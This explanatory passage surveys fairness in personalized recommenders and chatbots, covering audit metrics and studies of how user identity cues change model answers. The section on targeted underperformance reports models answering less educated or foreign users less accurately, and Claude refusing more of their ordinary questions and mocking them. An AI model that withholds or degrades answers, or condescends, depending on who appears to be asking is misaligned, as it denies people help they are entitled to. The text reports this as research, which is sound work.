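A gap of ten percentage points remains between the groups. The site could close it by showing Y to a random sixth of group A. That would lower group A's satisfaction to 70% without helping group B, which is what Do and colleagues object to.

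Asking each user satisfies everyone but requires an extra question. An audit of the results can still mislead. The site now shows X to 80% of group A and 30% of group B, so an auditor who compared only what each group saw would report a 50-point gap. A counterfactual test that changed only the user's age and kept their answer the same would find no difference.

Questions also have limits, because people skip them, and someone who has never bought insurance may not know how much a choice of doctors will matter to them.

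### The case for treating users differently

When people's circumstances differ, identical advice, such as to choose a high deductible, can be safe for one and dangerous for another.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, measured how much models' answers improve when the models are given facts about the user's circumstances. They assembled 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic, in which someone asks for personal advice, such as whether to leave a partner of five years. Six models answered with and without facts about the user, including age, job, health and emotional state. GPT-4o, which was given the facts in both cases, scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.8 without the facts to 4.0 with them. Human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o on a sample of 350 cases.

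Part of that rise has little to do with danger. The score averaged ratings for handling risk, showing empathy and fitting the user's situation, and an answer written with the facts of that situation will almost always fit it better than one written without them.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by scoring the same answers twice. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money. A judging model rated the answers first for a generic user and then for users described in profiles written by people with professional experience in those fields. For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). When up to five facts were added to the question, the rating rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. The researchers did not check the judging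 model against experts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Auditors who rate answers without knowing who received them can overrate the service that vulnerable people get. For real conversations, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) describes a practical remedy: building a profile from what each user has revealed so far and rating the advice against it. This standard is reasonable because it does not penalize the system for missing facts that the user had not yet revealed.

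Models given facts about a user may not use them well. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), models that received user profiles had an average safety score of only 21.3%. The average rose to 28.0% when the models first had to work out what to avoid telling each user. Results varied greatly between models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 83.5% with this method.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 fairness tests for language models reward them for ignoring differences between groups. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently. Under US law, for instance, a shop that bans headwear can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but may have to accommodate a hijab. They measured how often models correctly answer the questions that call for different treatment, and whether models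 distinguish between groups only when they should. Some existing methods for reducing bias made models worse at recognizing real differences.

Wang and colleagues also separate questions of fact from questions of value. Evidence can settle whether the law treats two groups differently, but whether it should depends on values, which test designers ought to state.

### Stereotyping and exploitation

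The same knowledge that makes advice safer can also be used to stereotype or exploit people. The safety experiments provide evidence that advice improves when models are given true facts about the user, but they don't show that a system should act on guesses. Real systems often guess, and in Zaman and Garimella's study, a model failed to identify half of the women.

Facts can mislead a model as well. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that a user's history can make a harmful request look legitimate.

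Another problem is whose interests the knowledge serves. The note that Dana is short of money could help a chatbot steer her away from a deductible she can't afford, or help a lender choose the ad most likely to tempt her. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants rated their comfort with different uses of an inference on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when other companies' tools acted on it.

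The evidence therefore supports only letting a system use facts that the user has provided, for the purpose the user had in mind, to give that user better advice. Using guesses about the user, or using facts for someone else's benefit, needs a separate justification.

### Fairness to the people being recommended

All five standards concern the person who receives the recommendations. Burke pointed out that many systems also affect the people who supply the items, such as job applicants, landlords, musicians and small businesses. He calls fairness to users C-fairness (for consumers) and fairness to suppliers P-fairness (for providers). Some systems need both. A rental site, for example, should show minority tenants homes like those it shows white tenants, and should also send well-qualified tenants to minority landlords as often as to white ones.

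Satisfying the user can be unfair to providers. *Personalization, Fairness and Post-Userism* describes a recruiter who mostly clicks on male candidates. A feedback loop then fills the recruiter's list mostly with men. The system is working well by the standards of pure personalization, but the essay argues that it should limit personalization and ensure some diversity in every list.

How much users lose when a system adjusts its recommendations for fairness depends on what it recommends. Any number of people can listen to the same song, so a music service can promote new artists with little loss to each listener. A job usually goes to one person, and showing it more often to one group may mean showing it less often to another.

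Do and colleagues show that fairness to providers can create envy among users. Suppose Dana rates a large insurer's plan at 1.0 and a small insurer's at 0.5, while Sam rates them at 1.0 and 0. To share exposure between the insurers, a system might show each one in proportion to its relevance to the user. Dana then sees the small insurer a third of the time, for an average value of 0.83, while Sam always sees the large one. Dana would be better off with Sam's recommendations, which are worth 1.0 to her.

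Showing everyone each insurer half the time removes the envy and benefits the small insurer, but it lowers Dana's value to 0.75 and Sam's to 0.5. The choice depends on how much the small insurer's chance of finding customers should count, which can't be calculated with a formula.

Recommendations affect some people who neither use nor supply the recommended items. Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019), in *Multi-stakeholder Recommendation and its Connection to Multi-sided Fairness*, treat these people as side stakeholders. For example, a food delivery app's recommendations influence where its couriers have to go.

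### Which standard suits which decision

Whether a difference in treatment is unfair depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, whether people's needs really differ, and how easily the user could notice and correct a mistake.

| Decision | Main standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a factual question or finding the lowest price | The same answers for everyone | The right answer does not depend on who asks |
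| Offering jobs, loans, housing or insurance | The same answers for people with the same relevant facts, plus a check on outcomes such as salary | A lost opportunity is costly and hard to notice, and clicks are weak evidence of what people want |
| Ranking music, films or posts | No envy, plus a check for equal quality | Tastes differ, and the check catches groups that the system serves badly |
| Advising on health or money | Equal quality, judged against each user's circumstances | The same advice can help one person and harm another |
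| Assigning a role or wording an explanation | Personal behaviour but not group statistics | A guess based on group membership can demean people and limit what they see |
| Using a fact outside the conversation where the user shared it | Contextual integrity | The user shared it for a particular purpose |

Where the items belong to people who depend on being seen, the auditor should add a check for fairness to providers.

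Several rows can apply to one request. Contextual integrity should come first, because it determines which facts the system may use. If Dana mentioned her illness while asking about a medicine, the site should ask before using that fact to choose her insurance. The site may use her self-employment to decide which plans to show, since it determines which ones she can buy. The site should not hide expensive plans because it guesses that she is poor, though she can sort the list by price herself. Before recommending a high deductible, the site should ask about her health and savings, because a wrong guess could harm her far more than answering would inconvenience her.

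## Measuring whether recommendations serve all users equally well

To apply the equal-quality standard, an auditor checks whether one group gets worse recommendations than another, which requires a score for each user's list. Researchers usually get these scores from old data by hiding some of the items a user chose and checking whether the system recommends them. Most research on fairness in recommender systems relies on such offline experiments, as Rampisela notes in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025).

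### Scoring a ranked list

An offline audit has five steps:

1. Choose the groups before looking at any results, for example by age or by how often people pick popular items.
2. Split the log by date. Train the system on the earlier part and hold back the later part.
3. Get a ranked list for each user and score it against that user's held-back choices.
4. Compare the average scores of the groups, then the scores of individual users.
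5. Test whether chance could have produced the gap.

A common score is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen described in 2002. A list earns points for each held-back choice it contains, and fewer points the lower the item appears:

DCG = sum over all ranks r of hit(r) / log₂(r + 1)

Here hit(r) is 1 if the item at rank r is one of the user's held-back choices and 0 otherwise. A hit is worth 1 point at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.5 at rank 3. NDCG is this total divided by the highest total the list could have reached, so a perfect list scores 1.

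Suppose Dana later looked closely at the two insurance plans that the site had ranked second and third. Her list earns 0.63 + 0.5 = 1.13 points. It would have earned 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 points if the site had ranked those plans first and second, so its NDCG is 1.13 / 1.63 = 0.69.

Now take 100 users with one held-back choice each. For 70 of them, the site ranks that plan first and scores 1. For the other 30, it ranks the plan third and scores 0.5. The average is

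(70 × 1 + 30 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.85

which looks good and hides the fact that the second group's score is half the first's. The harm may be even greater than the scores suggest. If the screen has room for only two plans, those 30 users never see the one they want. An auditor should therefore score only as many items as users actually see. Cut off at two plans, the second group's score falls to 0 and the average to 0.70.

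### Testing whether the gap could be chance

A simple way to test whether chance could explain a gap in scores between groups is to shuffle the group labels. Suppose an audit covers ten users, with seven in group A who each score 1 and three in group B who each score 0.5. There are 120 ways to choose which three users are labeled group B, and only one produces a gap as large as the real one. If group membership had nothing to do with the scores, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time. With more users, software shuffles the labels a few thousand times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one.

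Auditors who compare many groups will find some gaps by chance. At the usual 5% significance threshold, twenty comparisons with no real gaps produce one false alarm on average. In very large datasets, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant, so the size of a gap matters as well as whether it is real.

### Why minority tastes often get worse lists

Recommenders usually learn by reducing their total error across all logged interactions. If an adjustment improves predictions for 70 users and worsens them by the same amount for 30, it lowers the total, so training favours it. Less popular items also have fewer clicks to learn from, which makes their vectors less accurate. The result is popularity bias, a tendency to recommend well-known items too often. It hurts people with unusual tastes, whatever the size of their demographic group, so a small group with mainstream tastes may still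 get good recommendations.

Researchers used to report a single average for a whole dataset. In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) asked whether users of different ages and genders benefited equally. They found significant differences between men and women in two datasets and between age groups in one, and other researchers later reproduced these results. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) cites later work that documents unequal service by gender, age, taste and language.

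In real data, it is hard to tell whether a group gets low scores because the system serves it badly or because its choices are difficult to predict. A simulation avoids this problem because the researchers decide what each user likes. In *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025), a single simulated recommender served both mainstream and niche users. The niche users got much less of what they wanted, and the gap persisted throughout the simulation. This supports the explanation above, but the size of the gap depends on how the researchers designed the simulated users.

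### Equal groups can hide unequal individuals

Two groups can have the same average while their members fare very differently. Suppose the four users in group A score 1, 1, 0 and 0, and all four in group B score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, yet two people in group A got nothing useful.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, can measure both kinds of difference. It is the average difference between two scores picked at random, divided by twice the average score. A value of 0 means all scores are equal, and values near 1 mean that a few users get almost everything. In this example, the Gini index is 0 between the two groups but 0.375 across the eight individuals.

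In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in real data. They used four small open language models (versions of GLM, Llama, Ministral and Qwen) to recommend films, jobs and music, and scored the top ten items with NDCG. They divided users by three attributes at once, such as gender, age and occupation. The table shows the results for GLM when it was given users' histories but not their attributes.

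| Items | Users tested | Average NDCG | Users with no hit in the top ten | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 620 | 0.231 | 62% | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Jobs | 523 | 0.041 | 95% | 0.828 | 0.956 |
| Music | 16,611 | 0.462 | 34% | 0.162 | 0.462 |

For films, results were fairly similar across groups but very different across individuals. Because 62% of users scored zero, the Gini index for individuals could not be lower than 0.62, so most of its value of 0.705 comes from users for whom none of the ten films was a hit. Some of them may have been unlucky, because a film they would have enjoyed counts as a miss if they did not choose it during the test period. Averaging over a group smooths out much of this luck, which is one reason groups look more equal than individuals.

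The job results depend heavily on the measure. Individual users fared more equally with jobs than with films by standard deviation, another measure of spread (0.183 for jobs and 0.330 for films), but less equally by the Gini index. The standard deviation was low for jobs because nearly everyone scored close to zero. The group figure for jobs is also unreliable, because half of the 36 groups had seven members or fewer.

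Dividing users by more attributes generally widened the gaps between groups, while the differences within groups stayed almost as large as those among all users. Rampisela and colleagues also found that no measure of individual fairness reliably ranked the models in the same order as measures of group fairness across the three datasets, so an auditor has to report both.

### Taking account of which users are alike

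The Gini index counts every difference between two users as equally unfair. Individual fairness requires only that similar users get similar treatment. Someone who likes only obscure films may be harder to serve than someone who likes blockbusters, but two people with nearly identical histories should get about equally good recommendations.

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, proposed a measure called Pairwise User unFairness, or PUF. For each pair of users, it multiplies their similarity by the difference in their scores:

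PUF = average over all pairs of similarity(u, v) × |score(u) − score(v)|

The paper's formula counts every pair twice, but the paper's text describes the average given here. Similarity is a number from 0 to 1 based on the users' past choices, for example the number of items both chose divided by the number either chose.

Suppose Dana and Sam have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with a third user, Tom. If Dana and Sam both score 1 and Tom scores 0.5, then

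PUF = (0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 3 = 0.033

If Sam is the one who scores 0.5, then

PUF = (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 3 = 0.15

The Gini index is the same in both cases. PUF is 4.5 times higher in the second because the site served two similar people differently.

The researchers compared PUF with older measures on four datasets of music, video and film choices, using seven recommenders. In one test, they first gave every user relevant items, then switched 10% of users at a time to irrelevant ones. Unfairness should peak when half the users have good lists and fall to zero when nobody does. PUF and the standard deviation followed this pattern. The Gini index kept rising as the lists got worse, and an older measure that compares only the items shown to similar users barely changed.

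Another test assigned the largest score differences either to the least similar pairs or to the most similar ones. PUF stayed close to 0 in the first case and rose to almost 0.2 in the second. The older similarity measure stayed at about 0.8 in both cases.

A serious weakness of PUF is that it barely reflects how well a site serves users with unusual tastes. Tom resembles no other user, so the site can serve him badly with little effect on PUF. On the video dataset, where few users had much in common, PUF was 0.0003 or less for every recommender. PUF also tended to rank the least effective recommenders as the fairest, because users who all get poor lists have similar scores. Auditors who use PUF should therefore report it alongside average quality and a separate score for users with unusual tastes.

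### Comparing lists with and without a stated identity

A chatbot can recommend items without any log of a user's behaviour, so there may be no behaviour data to hold back for testing. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023) introduced a test for this situation, FaiRLLM, in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* They told ChatGPT "I am a fan of" a singer or film director and asked for 20 songs or films. They then repeated the request with an identity added, as in "I am a female fan of", and measured how much the two lists overlapped. They used 500 singers, 500 directors and eight attributes, including race, religion, age and occupation.

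One of FaiRLLM's measures of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of shared titles divided by the number of distinct titles in the two lists combined. If two lists of 20 share 15 titles, the similarity is 15 / 25 = 0.6. FaiRLLM averages the similarity for each group and subtracts the lowest average from the highest. The table shows some of the results for films.

| Identity stated | Similarity for the closest group | Similarity for the furthest group | Gap |
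|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.193 |
| Race | 0.491 | 0.325 | 0.166 |
| Gender | 0.545 | 0.459 | 0.086 |
| Religion | 0.406 | 0.341 | 0.065 |

The gaps for music were smaller, at 0.055 for religion and 0.018 for gender. When users named a continent, the lists for African fans differed most from the default list. This was still true when the researchers misspelled "African", and differences between continents persisted when they wrote the requests in Chinese.

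The gap measures how unevenly the lists change, not how much they change. Stating a religion altered the film lists a great deal for every group, but by similar amounts, so religion has the smallest gap in the table. A system that gave every religious group a completely different stereotyped list would have a gap of zero. Auditors should therefore report the similarities as well as the gap.

*FairEval* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash and added personality traits. Its personality score is 1 minus the average distance of each similarity from the mean, which makes a low score hard to get. Three personality types with similarities of only 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would still score 0.93. The reported results also need checking, because several rows for Gemini's film recommendations exactly match the figures that Zhang and colleagues had published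 for ChatGPT's music recommendations. Testing personality is still useful, since a chatbot can easily pick up on a user's personality.

### When a changed list is correct personalization

In *CFaiRLLM*, Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024) objected that FaiRLLM counts differences between lists as unfair regardless of whether users would like the new list better. If a woman who loves action films mentions her gender, a system that then recommends romances instead has stereotyped her, but one that recommends different action films she likes just as much leaves her no worse off.

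Their remedy requires users with known histories. They took 150 people from each of two public datasets, MovieLens for films and Last.fm for music, and described each person to a GPT model using ten items from their history. The model made recommendations with and without the person's gender, age group or both. The researchers then removed every item that did not appear among the person's held-back choices and measured the overlap between what remained. The results for films and gender were:

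| Films used to describe the user | Films compared | Similarity for men | Similarity for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All recommended | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.001 |
| Random | Liked only | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Top-rated | All recommended | 0.676 | 0.612 | 0.064 |
| Top-rated | Liked only | 0.068 | 0.053 | 0.015 |

Deldjoo and Di Noia concluded that counting only liked films makes the system look fairer, with gaps three to ten times smaller, but their figures do not consistently support this. With random films, the gap grew from 0.001 to 0.021. With top-rated films, the gap shrank, but so did all the similarities, probably because few of the recommended films were among the held-back choices. Relative to the men's score, the gap rose from 9% to 22%.

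The gaps were also larger when age and gender were stated together. That may reflect stronger stereotyping, but splitting 150 people into six groups makes extreme averages more likely by chance.

The objection is sound, but the remedy still measures overlap. If the first list contains two films a user likes and the second contains two different films the user likes, the overlap is zero even though both lists served the user equally well. A better method is to score each list separately against the held-back choices, then check whether stating an identity lowers the score more for some groups than for others.

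The 2025 experiments by Rampisela and colleagues came close to this, because they ran every model with and without users' attributes. Adding the attributes usually made little difference to quality or fairness. The clearest exception was Ministral's music recommendations. When the model received users' gender, age and country, its average NDCG fell by a third, from 0.310 to 0.208, and the Gini index between groups rose from 0.285 to 0.358. This is much stronger evidence of harm than a changed list, because the model became worse at finding music people went on to play.

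### What held-back choices cannot show

People can choose only from what they have seen. Suppose a job site has never shown women its best-paid jobs. The women's choices held back for testing will include none of those jobs, so a system that keeps hiding them can still score a perfect 1 for every woman. A fairer system that puts one of those jobs first would score lower, even if the women would have applied for it.

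An auditor has to collect new data to learn about choices that users never had. One way is to show randomly chosen items to a small, random share of users and record how they respond. The envy audit by Do and colleagues, which swaps users' recommendations, can also provide this data. Both methods need the company's cooperation, and both risk giving some users worse recommendations for a while.

People who stopped using the service are missing too, because they have no later choices to hold back for testing. Suppose half of a site's older users score 0.9 and the other half 0.3, for an average of 0.6. If the badly served half leave, the average for older users rises to 0.9 even though the system hasn't improved. Counting how many people in each group leave would reveal the problem.

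Researchers remove even more people when they prepare the data. The job dataset that Rampisela and colleagues used began with 321,000 applicants, but only 523 remained in the final test. The researchers excluded people with missing details or too few applications, and could test only those who had applied for jobs in the last part of the period. Such filters make the scores more reliable for the people who remain, but they remove occasional users, for whom a recommender has the least data. Auditors should therefore report how many people the filters removed from each group, and test newcomers separately.

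## Testing a chatbot by changing only who the user appears to be

After most chatbot requests, users make no later choice that an auditor could use to score the answer. If Dana asks for help with a cover letter, she gets one letter and never sees what someone else would have got. An auditor can produce that other letter with a counterfactual test, which repeats her request and changes only the cue about who is asking.

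Social scientists have long used this method on people. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious job applications with names like Emily or Greg had a 50% higher callback rate than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

### How to run the test

1. Collect requests that real users have made, and sort them by task.
2. Choose a cue, such as a name in the chatbot's memory, and prepare several versions of it for each group.
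3. Generate many answers to each request for each group, since answers vary by chance.
4. Show a rater the answers in pairs, without revealing which group received which.
5. Count how often a pair fits a harmful stereotype, then subtract how often a pair fits it in reverse.

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues developed this version of the test at OpenAI. They described it in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) and in a shorter account at the machine learning conference ICLR (2025). They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness to the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research had studied fairness to people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants.

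The test questions from that earlier research are a poor substitute for real requests. When the researchers mixed 18,900 prompts about decisions such as loan approvals with 18,900 real chats, a simple clustering program separated the two kinds almost perfectly. Hiding the groups from the rater also matters. When the researchers revealed which group had received each answer, their rater called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often still did after the groups were swapped.

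### What OpenAI tested

The researchers took 1.1 million English messages from ChatGPT Plus subscribers. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different reply might have led the user to write a different second message. A language model sorted the messages into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. These tasks covered about a third of all requests, so the researchers also tested a random sample of chats of every kind.

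They tested six OpenAI models: the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and its smaller version GPT-4o mini, and two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. They used 30 common American names to compare men and women, and another 320 names to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and White users, with the groups matched by gender. For each request, they collected answers under two names from each group, which gave four pairs to compare.

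GPT-4o rated each pair of answers. It classified whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. It rated each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, in case their order affected the rating.

The researchers then compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's. For gender, they chose 50 pairs of answers to public prompts and had 40 people judge each pair. They ran similar checks for race.

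| Groups compared | Correlation between GPT-4o and people | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White users | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White users | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White users | 0.34 | 42% |

The gender ratings are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the ratings for Hispanic users are weak evidence. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched people much better on the comparison for Hispanic users, with a correlation of 0.69. Auditors should try several raters before relying on one.

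### Working out the harmful-stereotype score

One public prompt was a request for "5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects 5% of the time and engineering projects 95% when its memory gave the user's name as Anthony. When the name was Ashley, it suggested education projects 48% of the time and engineering projects 52%.

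Suppose the rater sees a harmful stereotype whenever the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, and none when both get the same subject. The forward rate is the chance that a random pair of answers fits the stereotype. The reverse rate is the chance that the man gets education and the woman gets engineering:

forward rate = 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.456

reverse rate = 0.52 × 0.05 = 0.026

score = 0.456 − 0.026 = 0.430

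The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. If ChatGPT suggested education projects half the time to both users, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype even though the name had no effect. Another quarter would fit it in reverse, so the score would be zero. In general, if the woman gets education with probability a and the man with probability b, the score is

a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b = a − b

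which here is 0.48 − 0.05 = 0.43.

Measuring this takes more than a handful of answers. With ten answers per name, the margin of error on that gap of 43 percentage points would be about 34 points either way. With 100 answers per name, it would be about 11.

One prompt is not enough either. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", ChatGPT suggested engineering to each user 95% of the time. A chatbot's overall score is therefore the average over many prompts. A score of 0.1% could mean that one prompt in 430 behaves like the first version of the "ece" prompt and the rest show no difference, or that many prompts show tiny differences. Breaking the score down by task helps distinguish these cases. Measuring a rate near 0.1% to within 0.04 percentage points takes roughly 25,000 independent pairs.

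The average can hide stereotyping, because prompts that favour opposite stereotypes cancel each other out. Eloundou and colleagues rarely found prompts with negative scores, but auditors of other systems should check for them.

### What names changed in ChatGPT

Every model scored below 0.1% for harmful gender stereotypes on random chats. Scores were highest for open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2% when asked to write a story, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. The reverse rate was about a tenth of the forward rate, so chance explains little of what the rater flagged. Scores were generally lower for race than for gender, except in travel, where the chatbot might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

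OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that fewer than 1% of the differences that users' names caused in ChatGPT's answers reflected a harmful stereotype. One harmless difference was that stories for users with female-sounding names had female main characters slightly more often, which some users may like.

Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of answers. GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's replies to 100,000 random requests on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and tone. Ratings for men and women differed by less than 0.1%, and the largest difference between races was 0.15%. With so many requests, a substantial average difference would probably have shown up. But GPT-4o had no answer key, so an error it failed to recognize would not have lowered the rating.

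Stereotyping fell sharply after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer from a model that has already learned to follow instructions. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after this stage, on 18 tasks and a random sample of chats. Stereotyping scores after it were between 8% (GPT-4o mini) and 37% (GPT-4 Turbo) of the earlier scores. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", the earlier GPT-4o mini wrongly gave a user named Melissa an answer about infants and a user named Anthony one about genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that the answer was 11. Other changes made at the same stage may also have reduced stereotyping.

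OpenAI said in 2024 that it had made the test part of its standard evaluations. The published results cover older models and are limited to English text, two genders and names common in the United States. They also cannot reveal unfairness that depends on how people write, because every group's messages had the same wording.

### Worse answers for less educated users

Other researchers have found large differences in answer quality. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) studies targeted underperformance, in which a model gives some kinds of users worse answers than others. The researchers placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. The table shows the share of 1,000 science questions that each of three models answered correctly in one experiment.

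| User described | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian, but by less than one point for the highly educated one. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed here, though it fell by two to three points with another set of less educated users. Llama's accuracy fell with every biography, and was lower for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. This suggests that the drop came from the extra text rather than from favouring educated users.

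All three models also did significantly worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, when the biography described a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography.

Part of the problem was that Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they judged 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken English or talked about life in "my village". Claude may have been playing the person in the biography rather than addressing them, which would be a different fault from withholding an answer.

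The biographies were caricatures likely to prompt such mistakes. One described Alexei, a Russian villager who fished, tinkered with old cars and wrote in broken English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues generated many of the biographies with a language model and acknowledged that the caricatures might exaggerate the results. The models tested are also old, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how common it is now.

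### User profiles and emotional reasoning

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, put longer profiles into the memory of 15 models. They started with 30 people and wrote two versions of each, one with advantages such as inherited wealth and good connections, and one with disadvantages such as debt and isolation. The models took a standard test of emotional understanding. One question asks what Kevin most likely feels when he unexpectedly gets a promotion. The questions are about other people, so the user's background should not affect the answers. The researchers removed nine of the 42 questions after human reviewers suggested that people from different backgrounds might answer them differently.

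Both kinds of profile significantly changed the scores of 11 of the 15 models. Ten of those did worse with a profile, and GPT-OSS 20B did better. Some of the results were:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 80% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 85% | 65% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 76% | 71% |
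| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 59% | 66% |

Seven models scored significantly differently for the two kinds of profile. Six did better for advantaged users, by one to five percentage points, while Qwen2.5 7B did better for disadvantaged users.

The effect was less uniform than the count of 11 suggests. Phi-4-mini's score changed by less than half a point. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score without a profile was 69.05%, which is impossible on 33 questions but matches 29 correct answers out of the original 42. The comparison for that model may therefore be invalid.

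The gap between two profiles is better evidence of unfairness than the gap between a profile and no profile, because irrelevant text can lower a model's score more than information about the user does. When Fang and colleagues inserted unrelated earlier conversations before the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 69% to 44%, and GPT-OSS 20B's fell from 64% to 44%. Profiles had lowered Haiku's score by less than two points and raised GPT-OSS's. An auditor therefore needs a control with neutral text of similar length, as well as one with no added text.

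When the researchers varied only age, gender, religion and race, no group got worse responses from every model. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave women worse emotional advice than men, while a version of Qwen3 4B gave them slightly better advice. Adding a line about income, education or disability made no significant difference in the three models they checked, but they used only ten profiles for this test.

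### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different traits, so their results conflict less than they appear to. The name Ashley suggests a gender but reveals little about a user's education or command of English. The studies also measured quality differently, since OpenAI's study had no answer key and the other two did. But even for the same trait, results depend heavily on the cue used to signal it.

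In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for advice on health, salaries and the law, using questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender. They signalled race through a name, a stated identity, an earlier chat by someone of that race, or a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

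For each cue, the researchers measured how much the answer to every question differed from the answer with no cue. They then checked whether different cues changed the same answers in the same way. Two lists of names for the same race had almost identical effects, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and stated identities, 0.7 between chat histories and other cues, and only 0.49 between dialect and other cues. Black and White users whose race was signalled by the same kind of cue got more similar answers than users of the same race signalled by different kinds of cue.

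Changing the cue could reverse the result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue led to higher salaries or more "yes" answers for Black users, while another did so for White users. Results for gender also reversed in eight of the nine combinations. An audit using a single cue would have found a different direction of bias from most of the other cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

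One reason is that cues differ in how strongly they suggest a group. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 labeled users as Black in 99% of cases where a Black identity was stated, between 9% and 36% of cases with typically Black names, depending on the list of names, and fewer than 2% of cases with a Black person's chat history. A test based on names may therefore find no difference because the model has not connected the name with a race.

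Besides changing who the user appears to be, dialect alters the wording of the request, and a chat history adds text and new topics. The reading level of the prompt helped predict the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than the other two models' answers. People who write in that dialect could get different advice even if a model doesn't infer their race.

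Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found a similar pattern in seven models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families. They tested six cues on eight sets of questions and looked for differences by age, gender and race, which made 24 comparisons for each cue. A name in the system prompt (the company's hidden instructions) produced a significant difference in one comparison, real chat histories in nine, and an identity stated in the user's message in 20. In seven of the nine comparisons where chat histories made a difference, no other cue produced exactly the same differences.

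These results help explain why OpenAI found so little. It used names, which are a weak cue, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues put an explicit description next to the question. In OpenAI's study, stereotype scores for GPT-4o mini also depended on where the name was stored. They were about twice as high when it was in memory as when it was in custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. One likely reason is that a hidden message told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

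### Salary advice

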